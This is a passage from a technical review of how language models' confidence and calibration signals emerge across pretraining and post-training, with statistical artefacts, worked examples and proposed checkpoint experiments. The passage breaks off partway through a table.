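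The proportions differ in other models. Across the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, probes trained on 100,000 labels had 13% to 40% less error on the instruction-tuned versions than on the base versions. Post-training may therefore have added some information to these models, or made existing information easier to read even for a probe with plenty of labels.

These probes test whether a statement is true, which is different from whether the model's own answer is correct. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its activations may mark that statement as true, and it may also give Sydney as its answer with high confidence. The probe would then make the same mistake as the model and give no warning of it. Much of the improvement during pretraining could come from learning more facts, which doesn't necessarily improve a model's ability to identify the facts it lacks.

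Wu and Wei also ran no control tasks, which give a probe arbitrary labels to see how much it can learn on its own. Their paired sentences rule out many shortcuts based on individual words, but a probe trained on a million labels could still learn that some combinations are more plausible than others, such as a French name with a French birthplace.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, address the question more directly by predicting whether a pretraining checkpoint's own answers are right. One of their signals closely resembles semantic confidence. To compute it, they find the model's most likely responses with a beam search, group the equivalent ones, and add up the probabilities in each group.

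On TriviaQA, this signal had an AUROC of 0.884 for OLMo-3 7B and 0.903 for the 32B model, averaged over checkpoints from 40% to 100% of the way through pretraining. The signal therefore already discriminated well between questions before any post-training, at least for short factual answers.

Much of the signal probably came from telling easy questions from hard ones. When the researchers reused an earlier checkpoint's confidence levels for later checkpoints, the AUROC for the 7B model was still 0.832, even though those levels contained no information about what the model had learned since.

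To remove the effect of difficulty, Victor Wang and colleagues selected questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. They gave equal weight to cases where the earlier checkpoint was right and cases where the later one was, because later checkpoints usually know more. For OLMo-3 7B, the correct answer had the higher confidence in about 65% of these pairs, compared with 50% by chance. So base models' confidence carries some information about correctness beyond difficulty, though much less than the overall AUROC suggests.

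The researchers also trained LoRA adapters that make a checkpoint output a confidence level from 0 to 9. The table gives the adapters' AUROCs on TriviaQA.

| Adapter trained on | Tested at 10% of pretraining | Tested at 100% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint at 10% | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| The checkpoint at 100% | 0.671 | 0.885 |

An adapter trained a tenth of the way through pretraining worked almost as well on the finished base model as one trained on that model, but adapters trained on the finished model did not transfer as well to the early checkpoint. Victor Wang and colleagues suggest that features which form early tend to persist, while an adapter trained late may rely on features that didn't exist earlier. This analysis used one training seed, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the asymmetry is large. It suggests that usable information about correctness appears early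 in pretraining and that more forms of it develop later.

### Training that exposes confidence

If base models already hold such information, a relatively small change should be enough to bring it out. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to state its confidence after answering, with a reward equivalent to RLCR's.

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would score about 0.230, so the trained model must have learned to give different confidence levels to right and wrong answers.

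Junyu Guo and colleagues then examined the model with a logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into token probabilities. Before the training, the activations led to a high confidence number for right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, they led to a low number for many of the wrong answers. The model's internal representations otherwise stayed broadly similar, which the researchers take as a sign that the training sharpened a structure already present in the pretrained model.

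That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A similarity score for a whole set of activations could miss a new signal that occupies only a small part of them. And since the score compares a model before and after confidence training, it can't show when the original structure formed.

A second kind of training changed the model more, with considerable changes to the representations in the later layers. The model learned to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. It received the largest reward for a right answer without the marker and a penalty for a wrong answer without it. So even within one study, some training may mostly expose information already present, while other training may build something new to express it.

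*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model to calibrate the confidence of its post-trained version. It compares the two models on multiple-choice questions without using the correct answers. When both choose the same option, their intermediate layers behave similarly, but the post-trained model is more confident at the final layer. When they choose different options, their predictions diverge sharply at an intermediate layer.

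When the two models diverge little on a question, the method brings the post-trained model's probabilities closer to the base model's. When they diverge more, it gives more weight to matching how support for the chosen answer is spread over the later layers. The method uses both goals to set a single temperature, which the post-trained model then applies to every question.

This reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.108 to 0.029 and that of Qwen2.5 14B from 0.167 to 0.024. Temperatures fitted to the correct answers gave 0.015 and 0.023, respectively. As in Kadavath and colleagues' tests, a single temperature removed most of the overconfidence. Here, post-training obscured calibration that the base model already had.

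### Information that the reasoning itself creates

All these results concern factual statements or fairly short answers. With long reasoning, the trace can contain information that wasn't in the model when it read the question. Suppose a model calculates an answer of 42, then checks it by another method and gets 48. The disagreement is good evidence that something went wrong. No probe could have found that evidence in the base model's activations for the question, because it comes from the calculation.

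Post-training that teaches a model to check its work could therefore create a new confidence signal in its traces without giving the model any new self-knowledge before the trace begins. Whether this counts as exposing a signal or creating one depends on whether we compare models at the start of the trace or later in it. Probes on short statements therefore can't rule out Sharma and Chopra's claim about reasoning traces, though they make it less likely that a model first acquires information about its correctness during post-training.

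### Why a working probe is not enough

A successful probe shows that information is available in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, suppose a model is bad at chemistry and good at history. Its activations will differ between the two subjects, so a probe could predict errors quite well by recognising chemistry questions, even if the model never uses the subject to adjust its confidence.

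Victor Wang and colleagues showed that many different readouts can work on one model. They trained an adapter on two closely related checkpoints at once, with correct labels for the first and random labels for the second. Its performance generally collapsed on the second checkpoint but was unaffected on the first, so it had learned a way to predict correctness that was specific to the first. The adapters also did much worse on biomedical questions than on the general trivia they had been trained on. If they had been reading a single internal confidence signal, we would expect them to transfer better in both cases.

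Researchers in other areas have also found information in a model without showing that the model uses it. For example, they found a representation of the board in the activations of OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model relies on this representation to choose legal moves.

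To show that a model uses its confidence information, researchers would have to change that information and check whether the model's behavior changes. They could find the direction in the activations that predicts a wrong answer, shift the activations along it while the model reasons, and measure whether token entropy rises or the model hedges more. If neither changed, a probe that reads this direction would still be useful for detecting errors, but the model's visible hesitation would have to have another source.

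## How metrics, entropy formulas and benchmarks can create or hide the effect

The correlation between low entropy and correct answers can also come from the choice of benchmark, whatever produces the low entropy inside the model. The simplest case is a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy problems, of which a model gets 90 right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 30 right. Its entropy is low on every easy problem and high on every hard one, but among problems of the same kind, entropy has nothing to do with correctness. The model has 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 6,300 pairs (90 × 70), the right answer is to an easy problem and the wrong one to a hard problem, so the right answer has the lower entropy. In 300 pairs (30 × 10), the right answer has the higher entropy. The other 3,000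 pairs come from problems of the same kind, and entropy orders them no better than a coin toss:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{6300 + 0.5 \times 3000}{9600} \approx 0.81$$

On the hard problems alone, the AUROC is 0.5, so two researchers could test the same model on different benchmarks and reach opposite conclusions about whether its entropy predicts errors. The AUROC also depends on the proportion of easy to hard problems, and is 0.70 when there are nine easy problems for every hard one.

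Cohen's d has the same weakness. If entropy averages 0.3 bits on the easy problems and 0.6 on the hard ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group, d is 3. That is larger than any effect Sharma and Chopra found on GPQA.

A confidence score can be well calibrated even if it reflects only how hard the question is. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of evenly varying difficulty, with ten answers each. They set each answer's confidence to the probability of answering that question correctly, so all ten answers to a question got the same score. This score had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, although it could not separate right from wrong answers to the same question. When they tested ten real confidence methods on eleven models, most had a similar weakness and struggled to give different confidence to answers with different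 meanings.

A signal that tracks difficulty is still useful for deciding which problems need more computation. But it doesn't establish Sharma and Chopra's interpretation of their results, that a model can tell when it has reached the right answer.

### How much of the signal is difficulty?

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of discrimination separately. The study collected 512 traces per problem from each of five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, for a total of 660,480. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three benchmarks. "All pairs" compares every right trace with every wrong one, and "same problem" compares only right and wrong traces for the same problem. The confidence score is the one from Fu and colleagues that Li and colleagues used in their training comparison.

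| Model | Entropy, all pairs | Entropy, same problem | Confidence score, all pairs | Confidence score, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.736 | 0.482 | 0.862 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.737 | 0.509 | 0.844 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.833 | 0.622 | 0.835 | 0.618 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.588 | 0.422 | 0.760 | 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.639 | 0.513 | 0.680 | 0.526 |
| Average | 0.707 | 0.509 | 0.797 | 0.584 |

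The average AUROC of mean trace entropy is 0.707 when responses are pooled across problems, but falls to 0.509 when right and wrong responses are compared only within the same problem. Nearly all of the apparent signal therefore comes from differences between problems. This isn't visible in the pooled AUROC because about 99% of its right–wrong pairs come from two different problems.

This result bears directly on the emergence claim because it comes from GPT-OSS-20B, one of Sharma and Chopra's three models, on the same benchmarks. They had one first-step answer per problem, so every comparison between a right and a wrong answer in their main results involves two different problems. Their large effects could therefore appear even if a model's entropy reflected only problem difficulty.

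Difficulty may also explain why the reported effects were larger on AIME than on GPQA. In Zhou and colleagues' data, entropy ranked traces for different problems better on AIME 2024 (0.751) and AIME 2025 (0.707) than on GPQA (0.668). For traces on the same problem, it did better on GPQA (0.534) than on AIME 2024 (0.491) or AIME 2025 (0.504).

Problems that a model always or never solves account for part of the gap, because they affect only the comparison between problems. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 865 of 1,290 model-problem combinations that had both right and wrong traces. When two problems had different success rates, the one with the lower average entropy had the higher success rate with a frequency of 0.664 on all problems and 0.608 on the restricted set. The corresponding figure within problems was 0.532, this time giving each problem equal weight. None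 of the five models is a base model, so the study can't show how post-training changed either kind of discrimination.

Trace length is more exposed than entropy to the effect of problem difficulty. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, defined difficulty as the share of other models that got a problem wrong. On two sets of competition maths problems, the rank correlation with difficulty was 0.49 and 0.57 for trace length, but 0.26 and 0.24 for mean trace entropy. Even among problems that the tested model got right, the average correlation was 0.54 for length and 0.14 for entropy.

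Verbalised confidence seems to retain more information when difficulty is fixed. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares only attempts at questions with the same estimated difficulty. Across nine benchmarks and four models, verbalised confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74. Questions with the same estimate can differ in actual difficulty, so this control is weaker than comparing attempts at one question.

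### ECE depends on accuracy, bins and sample size

A model that always states a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of 0.15 on a dataset where it gets 75% right and 0.33 on one where it gets 57% right. Devic and colleagues report these ECEs for one model on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and attribute the difference entirely to accuracy. Xie and colleagues explain the lower ECE of their GRPO and DPO models in the same way.

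ECE and AUROC can also rank two models in opposite orders. On MMLU, Devic and colleagues found similar accuracy and Brier scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and iw-SFT, a reasoning model built from it, but the original model had the better ECE and the reasoning model had the better AUROC. On a medical dataset, changing only the prompt produced a similar split for Skywork-OR1. When the model stated its confidence as a phrase, its confidence in nearly all answers was close to its overall accuracy, so its ECE was very low. When it gave a number instead, its confidence varied more, which came with a worse ECE but a better AUROC.

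Small samples raise ECE because it adds up absolute gaps. Random gaps above and below zero can't cancel between bins. If a bin has $n_m$ answers and the model is perfectly calibrated at confidence $p$, the expected gap is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}$$

A perfectly calibrated model whose answers are spread evenly over ten bins has an expected ECE of roughly 0.2 with 30 questions, 0.07 with 198, 0.04 with 500 and 0.01 with 10,000. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so an ECE of 0.07 on it could come from a perfectly calibrated model. Using more bins raises the expected ECE because each bin has fewer answers. With 500 questions, going from ten bins to twenty raises it from about 0.04 to 0.06.

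This bias can distort a comparison between a base model and its post-trained version. Suppose the base model is perfectly calibrated, with its confidence spread over all ten bins, while reinforcement learning has pushed the post-trained model's confidence into a single bin, 0.20 above its accuracy. On 198 questions, we would expect an ECE of about 0.07 for the base model and 0.20 for the post-trained model. Random error hardly raises the second figure because the post-trained model's measured accuracy would nearly always be below its confidence. The measured difference would be about 0.13 instead of 0.20, understating the increase in calibration error by about a third.

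Too few bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of answers with confidences of 0.65 and 0.75. The answers at 0.65 are right 85% of the time, and those at 0.75 are right 55% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so it adds nothing to the ECE. Separate bins would each have a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy.

A researcher can check for small-sample bias by using each answer's confidence as its probability of being right, simulating right and wrong answers many times, and computing the ECE each time. This shows the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test. The Brier score doesn't need bins, but it also depends on accuracy.

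### What AUROC and voting can miss

AUROC can be well above chance even when nearly all answers have the same confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683 in models that gave most of their answers the maximum confidence. Only 3% to 13% of the answers had lower confidence, and these accounted for all of the AUROC above the chance level of 0.5. For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and gives reduced confidence to only ten of its wrong answers, its AUROC is 0.625. Reduced confidence reliably indicates an error in this case, but the other 30 errors have the same confidence as the right answers.

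Voting accuracy can hide a signal's ability to discriminate between right and wrong traces. Zhou and colleagues give the example of five traces for one problem, four of which reach the same wrong answer. The right trace has a confidence of 2 and each wrong trace has 1. Confidence ranks the traces perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins a confidence-weighted vote by 4 to 2. So when a weighted vote fails, as in most of Althoubi's tests, the failure is weak evidence that the signal contains no information.

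A yes-or-no threshold, such as statistical significance, can also hide a weak signal or make a gradual improvement look like a sudden one.

### The formula can decide the result

In the table above, the confidence score has a within-problem AUROC of 0.632 for Qwen3-8B, while entropy has 0.482 on the same traces and correctness labels. A study that used only entropy would find no within-problem discrimination, even though the confidence score shows some.

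One possible reason is that entropy is almost zero whenever one token has nearly all the probability. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.999 and nineteen others share the rest equally. The entropy is about 0.016 bits. If the leading token's probability rises to 0.99999, the entropy falls to 0.0002 bits, a tiny change compared with the entropy of a forking token at 1.5 bits. But the confidence score rises from about 9.4 to 13.7, because it averages the logarithms of the small probabilities. Differences among routine tokens can therefore change the confidence score while barely affecting mean entropy.

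Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods also used the confidence score, so the advantage of their GRPO model may not hold for entropy.

Entropy also varies with the kind of text. Zhou and colleagues found that it averaged 0.535 nats for tokens containing words, 0.238 for punctuation and formatting, 0.163 for mathematical symbols and 0.047 for digits. At these rates, a trace of half words and half digits would average about 0.29 nats, and one of 80% words and 20% digits would average 0.44. The difference is about 0.15 nats, or 0.21 bits, which is roughly the gap between right and wrong answers from Qwen3 on AIME 2024. If wrong traces contain more discussion and less calculation, they can have higher entropy even if the model is no less certain of each kind of token. This difference in style may itself predict errors, but it can vary with the model's training and the subject.

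When Zhou and colleagues gave the four kinds of token equal weight, within-problem AUROC rose slightly for most models. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.674 to 0.684. They used the logit gap for this test, which is the difference in raw score between the most likely token and the twentieth.

Vocabulary also affects mean token entropy. When a word took two tokens, the first had an average entropy of 0.447 nats and the second only 0.050, because the first piece usually determines the rest. That is about 0.50 nats for the word, or 0.25 per token, whereas a vocabulary with a single token for the same word would give about 0.50 per token. Models that split words into more pieces therefore tend to have lower mean entropy, which makes it risky to compare entropy levels between model families.

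### Averaging can dilute a local signal

Suppose entropy differs between right and wrong traces only in the last tenth of the trace. The difference there is 0.1 bits and the standard deviation is also 0.1, so d is 1 and the AUROC is about 0.76. In the other nine tenths, entropy has a standard deviation of 0.05 across traces and is unrelated to correctness. If the two parts vary independently, averaging over the whole trace reduces the difference to 0.01 bits but the standard deviation only to about 0.046, so d falls to 0.22 and the AUROC to 0.56.

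Zhou and colleagues' results show a milder version of this. Near the start of a trace, the logit gap ranked problems by difficulty but was close to chance at separating correct from incorrect traces for the same problem. Information about correctness was more concentrated near the end. The average within-problem AUROC was 0.633 over the tokens of the final answer and 0.615 over the full trace. Weighting votes by the last 500 tokens gave 79.71% accuracy, compared with 79.45% for the full trace and 78.71% for a plain majority vote.

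Dilution usually weakens discrimination, and can weaken it more for models that write long traces, so it could hide an improvement from reasoning training. Scoring fixed-length windows counted from the end of the trace would help reveal any such improvement.

### Truncation of the vocabulary, temperature and quantisation

Entropy computed from the twenty most likely tokens leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose that at some step these twenty have 80% of the probability, and that their entropy is 3 bits when their probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, as Sharma and Chopra do. If 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 20% equally, the full entropy is about 5.1 bits. Leaving the twenty probabilities unscaled, as Zhou and colleagues do, gives about 2.7 bits.

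Truncation hardly changes confident steps because the omitted tokens have almost no probability. It therefore tends to reduce the gap between certain and uncertain text, especially for models with flatter distributions. The effect is often smaller than in this example. Sharma and Chopra say that the top twenty tokens typically cover more than 95% of the probability, and that going from five tokens to twenty barely changed their effect size.

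The entropy values changed much more. When entropy was computed from five tokens, GPT-OSS-20B's right answers averaged 0.685 bits and its wrong ones 0.763. When it was computed from twenty, right answers averaged 0.845 bits. A threshold is therefore valid only for the formula used to set it. A program that used 0.845 as its threshold but computed entropy from five tokens would accept most of the wrong answers too.

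Sampling temperature can reverse the ranking of two traces. For example, suppose two traces each have ten tokens, with two candidates at each step. In trace A, the leading candidate always has a probability of 0.9. In trace B, four steps are evenly split and six are certain.

| Temperature applied to the probabilities | Mean entropy, trace A | Mean entropy, trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.47 bits | 0.40 bits |
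| 0.7 | 0.25 bits | 0.40 bits |

Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the 0.9 candidate but leaves an even split unchanged. Trace A therefore looks less certain than trace B at temperature 1 but more certain at 0.7. Sharma and Chopra sampled at 0.7 but don't say whether they recorded the probabilities before or after applying the temperature. The logit gap avoids this problem because temperature divides every gap by the same constant.

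At a low temperature, the model also samples unlikely tokens less often, so the later text may be more predictable. Rescoring a finished trace at temperature 1 corrects the probabilities but doesn't change which tokens were sampled.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, slightly changes the score of every candidate token. This can raise or lower entropy, and there is no general reason to expect either. Researchers can check the effect by running the quantised and unquantised versions on the same finished traces, so that differences in the text can't affect the result. Comparing traces newly written by each version would then show whether quantisation also changes the model's answers.

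### Chat formats

A chat format can make a base model look worse than it is, because pretraining may not have prepared it for that format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) found that the official chat format substantially reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised base model, only restored the accuracy it had without the format.

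If the format lowers accuracy more than confidence, the base model will look overconfident, and later training will seem to improve its calibration. The format can also favour the base model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it increased the ECE of instruction-tuned models. A fair comparison requires testing each model with and without the format.

### Unfinished traces and missing answers

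When a trace reaches the token limit before giving an answer, the grader may count it as wrong. This can create discrimination. Suppose 100 finished traces include 70 right and 30 wrong ones, and entropy says nothing about which are which. Another 20 traces hit the limit, count as wrong, and all have higher entropy than the finished ones. The AUROC is then

$$\frac{20}{50} \times 1 + \frac{30}{50} \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

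An unfinished trace may have higher mean entropy because it lacks a final summary. If 8,000 tokens of reasoning average 0.5 bits and a 1,000-token summary averages 0.1, the finished trace has a mean of about 0.46. Without the summary, the mean is 0.50. But a model can also reach the token limit by repeating itself, and repeated text is easy to predict. These traces would have low entropy and count as wrong, which would hide discrimination or even reverse it.

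Raising the limit is the best check. Reporting results for finished traces separately also helps, but leaving out unfinished ones makes the set of problems easier, because hard problems are more likely to reach the limit.

Missing confidence values can introduce a different bias. In the study of small instruction-tuned models with saturated confidence, the program failed to read the output for 18.8% of correct answers but only 10.1% of incorrect ones. If a model with 60% accuracy had these failure rates, dropping the unreadable cases would lower its apparent accuracy to 57.5% and make it look slightly more overconfident than it is.

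### Memorised problems

If a problem and its solution were in the pretraining data, a model can reproduce the answer with low entropy. Memorised problems then have the same effect as the easy problems in the opening example. Suppose a model has memorised 40% of a benchmark, and on those problems it has low entropy and gets 95% right. On the rest, it gets 40% right, and its entropy is higher but unrelated to correctness. The pooled AUROC is 0.78, but it would be 0.5 on new problems.

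Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving models the first part of a problem and checking whether they could complete it word for word. The table shows how often the models did so after seeing the first 60% of the text.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
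| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, released after the Qwen2.5 models, the figures were 2% for Qwen and 1% for Llama. Mathematical skill doesn't easily explain this pattern, since a model normally can't solve a problem without the whole question. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3.

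They did not measure calibration, so the step from memorisation to apparent calibration is an inference. Their token probabilities give it some support. Before reinforcement learning, correct answers typically had a high probability on MATH-500 but a probability of about 0.5 on new ten-step arithmetic problems. However, the tasks are very different, and long decimal answers would be harder to predict even if no answers had been memorised.

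Reinforcement learning could strengthen the imitation. Several teams have found that Qwen models improve on MATH-500 even when the reward is random, and Wu and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They attribute the improvement to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each token's probability can move in an update. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping only limits decreases. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely.

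If those tokens belong to memorised answers, accuracy and confidence can rise together without the model learning anything about its own errors. On new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) examines how RLVR activates such memorised shortcuts.

Contamination affects the earlier evidence unevenly. Li and colleagues started from a Qwen2.5 model and used MATH-500 and AMC, which Wu and colleagues found to be contaminated. But the largest gain from filtering in Li and colleagues' GRPO model was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B showed no more sign of memorisation than Llama, so memorisation during pretraining is unlikely to explain that gain. Memorisation is harder to rule out for Sharma and Chopra's Qwen3 model, because Alibaba released it in July 2025, after the AIME 2025 problems became public.

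### Answer format, answer keys and extreme accuracy

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions limit the AUROC even for models that, unlike Llama in Sharma and Chopra's study, score well above chance. If a model knows half the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its AUROC can be at most 0.9. With open-ended questions, guesses would almost never be right, so the limit would be close to 1.

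Devic and colleagues found that trace length and verbalised confidence both tended to have lower AUROCs on very hard open-ended questions, where accuracy was poor. Accuracy on their main datasets ranged from 37% to 90%, so averages across them may not apply to a benchmark that a model mostly fails.

When a model's accuracy is very high, errors in the answer key can greatly lower its measured AUROC. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, at random, and the model's confidence has a true AUROC of 0.80. If the model answers 95% of 1,000 questions correctly, it makes 50 real errors, and the faulty keys mark about 48 correct answers as wrong. Nearly half of the answers marked wrong are therefore correct, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.65. For a model with 60% accuracy, correct answers are a much smaller share of those marked wrong, and the AUROC falls only to 0.78.

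The bias works against the more accurate model, so it can hide an improvement in discrimination after training. It also makes justified confidence look like overconfidence. Experts can check for this by re-marking the answers counted as wrong, but they should also re-mark some of those counted as right, or they will find only the marking mistakes that lowered the model's score.

### Rewording the question

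Qwen3-8B correctly answered a problem about complex numbers in its original form. Bao and colleagues then rewrote the problem in seven ways that kept the mathematics the same. The model chose the right option for two versions and the same wrong option for three, and gave no readable answer for the other two. Moving the equation in front of the question was enough to change the answer.

Confidence may be more stable than calibration when a prompt is reworded. Xia and colleagues found that most methods gave similar confidence across rewordings as long as the model's answer kept the same meaning. But if a rewording changes the answer from right to wrong and confidence stays high, the model becomes overconfident on that question.

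A single prompt can favour one model by chance, or because its developer trained it on similar prompts. Averaging over several wordings reduces this risk. If results vary more between wordings than between models, the ranking of the models could depend on a detail of the prompt.

### Artefacts and checks

| Artefact | Likely direction of bias | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard problems pooled together | Creates discrimination | Compare several traces for the same problem |
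| Different accuracy across models or datasets | Raises or lowers ECE without any change in confidence | Report accuracy, AUROC and Brier score as well |
| Few questions or many bins | Raises ECE, especially for a well-calibrated model with widely spread confidence | Simulate the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
| Too few bins | Lowers ECE when opposite errors cancel | Repeat with different numbers of bins |
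| Most answers at the maximum confidence | Lets a few answers produce the whole AUROC | Report the share of tied answers |
| Averaging over a long trace | Usually hides a local signal | Score windows of fixed length |
| Different mixtures of words, symbols and digits | Creates or hides discrimination | Average each kind of token separately |
| Entropy from the top 20 tokens only | Lowers high entropies and can hide discrimination | Recompute with more tokens or the full vocabulary |
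| Low temperature applied to the recorded probabilities | Lowers entropy and can reorder traces | Rescore the same text at temperature 1 |
| Quantisation | Unknown in advance | Rescore the same text with the uncompressed model |
| Chat format used on a base model | Can make the base model look overconfident and exaggerate later gains | Test every model with and without the format |
| Traces cut off at the token limit | Creates discrimination if their entropy is high, hides it if they repeat themselves | Raise the limit and report finished traces separately |
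| Unreadable outputs dropped | Exaggerates overconfidence if right answers fail more often | Report failures separately for right and wrong answers |
| Memorised problems | Creates discrimination and apparent calibration | Use problems written after the model's training |
| Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions | Hides discrimination | Ask the same questions without options |
| Wrong answer keys | Hides discrimination and exaggerates overconfidence, especially in accurate models | Re-mark supposed errors and a sample of right answers |
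| A single wording of the prompt | Can favour either model | Repeat with several equivalent wordings |

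## Experiments that could settle the question

Good controls can establish whether entropy separates correct traces from incorrect ones for the same problem, but not which stage of training is responsible. To identify the stage, researchers have to compare versions of one model that differ in a known way, and agree before anyone sees the results on which outcome would favour which explanation.

### Five rival hypotheses

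The signal in dispute is within-problem discrimination by token probabilities, with mean trace entropy as the main case. Five explanations are still in play:

- RLVR creates the signal. This is the most specific form of Sharma and Chopra's claim. Rewarding correct answers would make right traces less hesitant than wrong ones, and no earlier stage would do so.
- Any training on long reasoning creates it. SFT on a stronger model's traces would then work about as well as reinforcement learning.
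- Post-training exposes what the base model held. The base model would already have information about which traces are right, and later training would make it show up in average entropy.
- The effect is an artefact of problem difficulty, trace length, memorised problems or the choice of formula.
- Post-training keeps the ranking but damages calibration. Right traces would rank above wrong ones equally well before and after, while confidence rises faster than accuracy.

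Some of these explanations can be true together. For example, a base model could hold the information, and post-training could both expose it and inflate the numbers. But if SFT on long traces produces the signal, RLVR isn't necessary for it.

### Design 1: measure every stage of one open model

The experiment that needs the least compute involves no new training. Researchers take a model with a released checkpoint from the end of each training stage, give every checkpoint the same problems, and see at which stage calibration first appears.

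OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI, suits these experiments well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter base model is post-trained in three separate branches. The Think branch learns to reason at length, the Instruct branch learns to answer more directly, and the RL-Zero branch applies RLVR directly to the base model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the OLMo and Tülu checkpoints available in early October 2026, none of which required special access. *Coopshift* (2026) adds sets of base, SFT and later checkpoints from other developers.

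| Model | Stages available | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Think | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | The base model has already seen some reasoning traces |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Its SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Base, RLVR | No SFT or DPO in between |
| OLMo-2 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, final model | An older family |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Meta trained the base model |
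| DeepSeekMath 7B | Base, SFT, GRPO | A maths specialist |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | Base, SFT, reinforcement learning from human feedback | The reward in this checkpoint's last stage is not RLVR |

Outsiders can't use this design on the commercial reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because they have access to neither the models' token probabilities nor their base versions.

OLMo-3's developers deliberately included thinking traces and instruction data in midtraining, a 100-billion-token stage between the main pretraining and the finished base model (Ettinger et al.). The base model therefore isn't a clean baseline for measuring the effect of post-training, so researchers should also test a checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining.

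The Instruct branch is also a poor control for long-reasoning training, because its SFT continues from the Think SFT checkpoint. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared the two SFT checkpoints on maths and general-knowledge questions. The Think version acknowledged uncertainty in 33.1% of its answers, and the Instruct version in only 1.0%. Hedging was therefore common before any DPO or RLVR, and further SFT made it rare. In both versions, answers that hedged were less often right, so how often a model hedges needs to be measured separately from how well hedging predicts errors.

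Researchers have already used this design for other properties. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much the answers of 13 OLMo-3 checkpoints varied. The Think branch lost 62% of the base model's diversity in meaning at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% at RLVR. The Instruct model had lost 38% by the end of SFT, then lost another 23% at DPO and 5% at RLVR. RL-Zero kept 93%. If answers became more alike mainly at SFT, semantic confidence probably rose mainly there too, though the study didn't measure calibration. It also removed the reasoning before computing diversity, so its results don't cover trace entropy.

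*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how strongly OLMo-3 responded to incoherent descriptions of a source's methods after SFT, DPO and each of two rounds of RLVR. The score fell from 0.44 after SFT to 0.39 after DPO, then rose to 0.53 and 0.61 after the RLVR rounds. Comparing only the SFT and final models would have missed the dip, and starting at DPO would have exaggerated the overall effect of post-training.

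The closest existing experiment on confidence is by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked each Tülu 3 checkpoint 22,267 short factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 96% |
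| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 92% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 88% |
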